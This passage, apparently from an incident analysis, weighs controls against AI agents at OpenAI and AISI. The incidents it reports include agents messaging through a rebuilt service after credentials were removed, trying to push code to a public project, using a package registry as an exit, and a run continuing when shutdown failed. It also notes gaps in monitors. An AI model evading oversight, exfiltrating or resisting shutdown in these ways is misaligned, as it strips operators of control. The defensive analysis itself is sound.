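Mutual TLS probably would not have prevented any of these incidents. The agents mostly started with access that their operators had given them, and a certificate would have confirmed their identity without limiting what they did. Giving each workload its own credentials would have made OpenAI's agents easier to trace, but the evidence that this would have stopped the attack is weak. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but agents were exchanging messages through the rebuilt service by 8 July.

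The case for network restrictions is the strongest. AISI's agents used internet access provided for downloading tools. A proxy that allowed downloads only from a few listed sites and blocked uploads would probably have stopped the attempt to add code to a public project. This is an inference, but AISI's decision to add detailed network controls supports it.

The advice to give an agent a private copy of a package registry is incomplete, because the registry can become a way out if it fetches new material from the internet on request. This happened to OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. The coding agent's registry should therefore have no internet access of its own and hold a fixed set of libraries, which a separate system checks and then adds. An egress proxy needs internet access, so it needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox.

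The closest thing to evidence for per-event authorisation is a test that OpenAI ran after the July incident. The company gave records of the agents' behaviour to the automated reviewer that checks risky tool calls in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own product. They also don't show how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged, or what the agents would have tried after a refusal.

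A fixed policy might have worked better at AISI, because "no posts to public projects" is an easy rule to write. But the rule would have worked only for actions that reached the supervisor, and an agent that can run any shell command has many ways to post something.

Better logs would have helped the investigators more than the victims. OpenAI received alerts in June and July that its staff could read, but it had no rule requiring the run to stop after such an alert until somebody showed that it was safe to continue.

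The September failure suggests how to build that rule into the system. OpenAI's run could end only if the shutdown worked, so it continued when the shutdown failed. A run could instead need new permission every five minutes and stop if none arrived. If the alert had stopped the next permission from being issued, the run would have ended within five minutes, assuming that whatever broke the shutdown didn't also break the permission check. The coding agent's operator can test such a rule by raising a false alarm during a harmless task and timing how long the agent keeps working.
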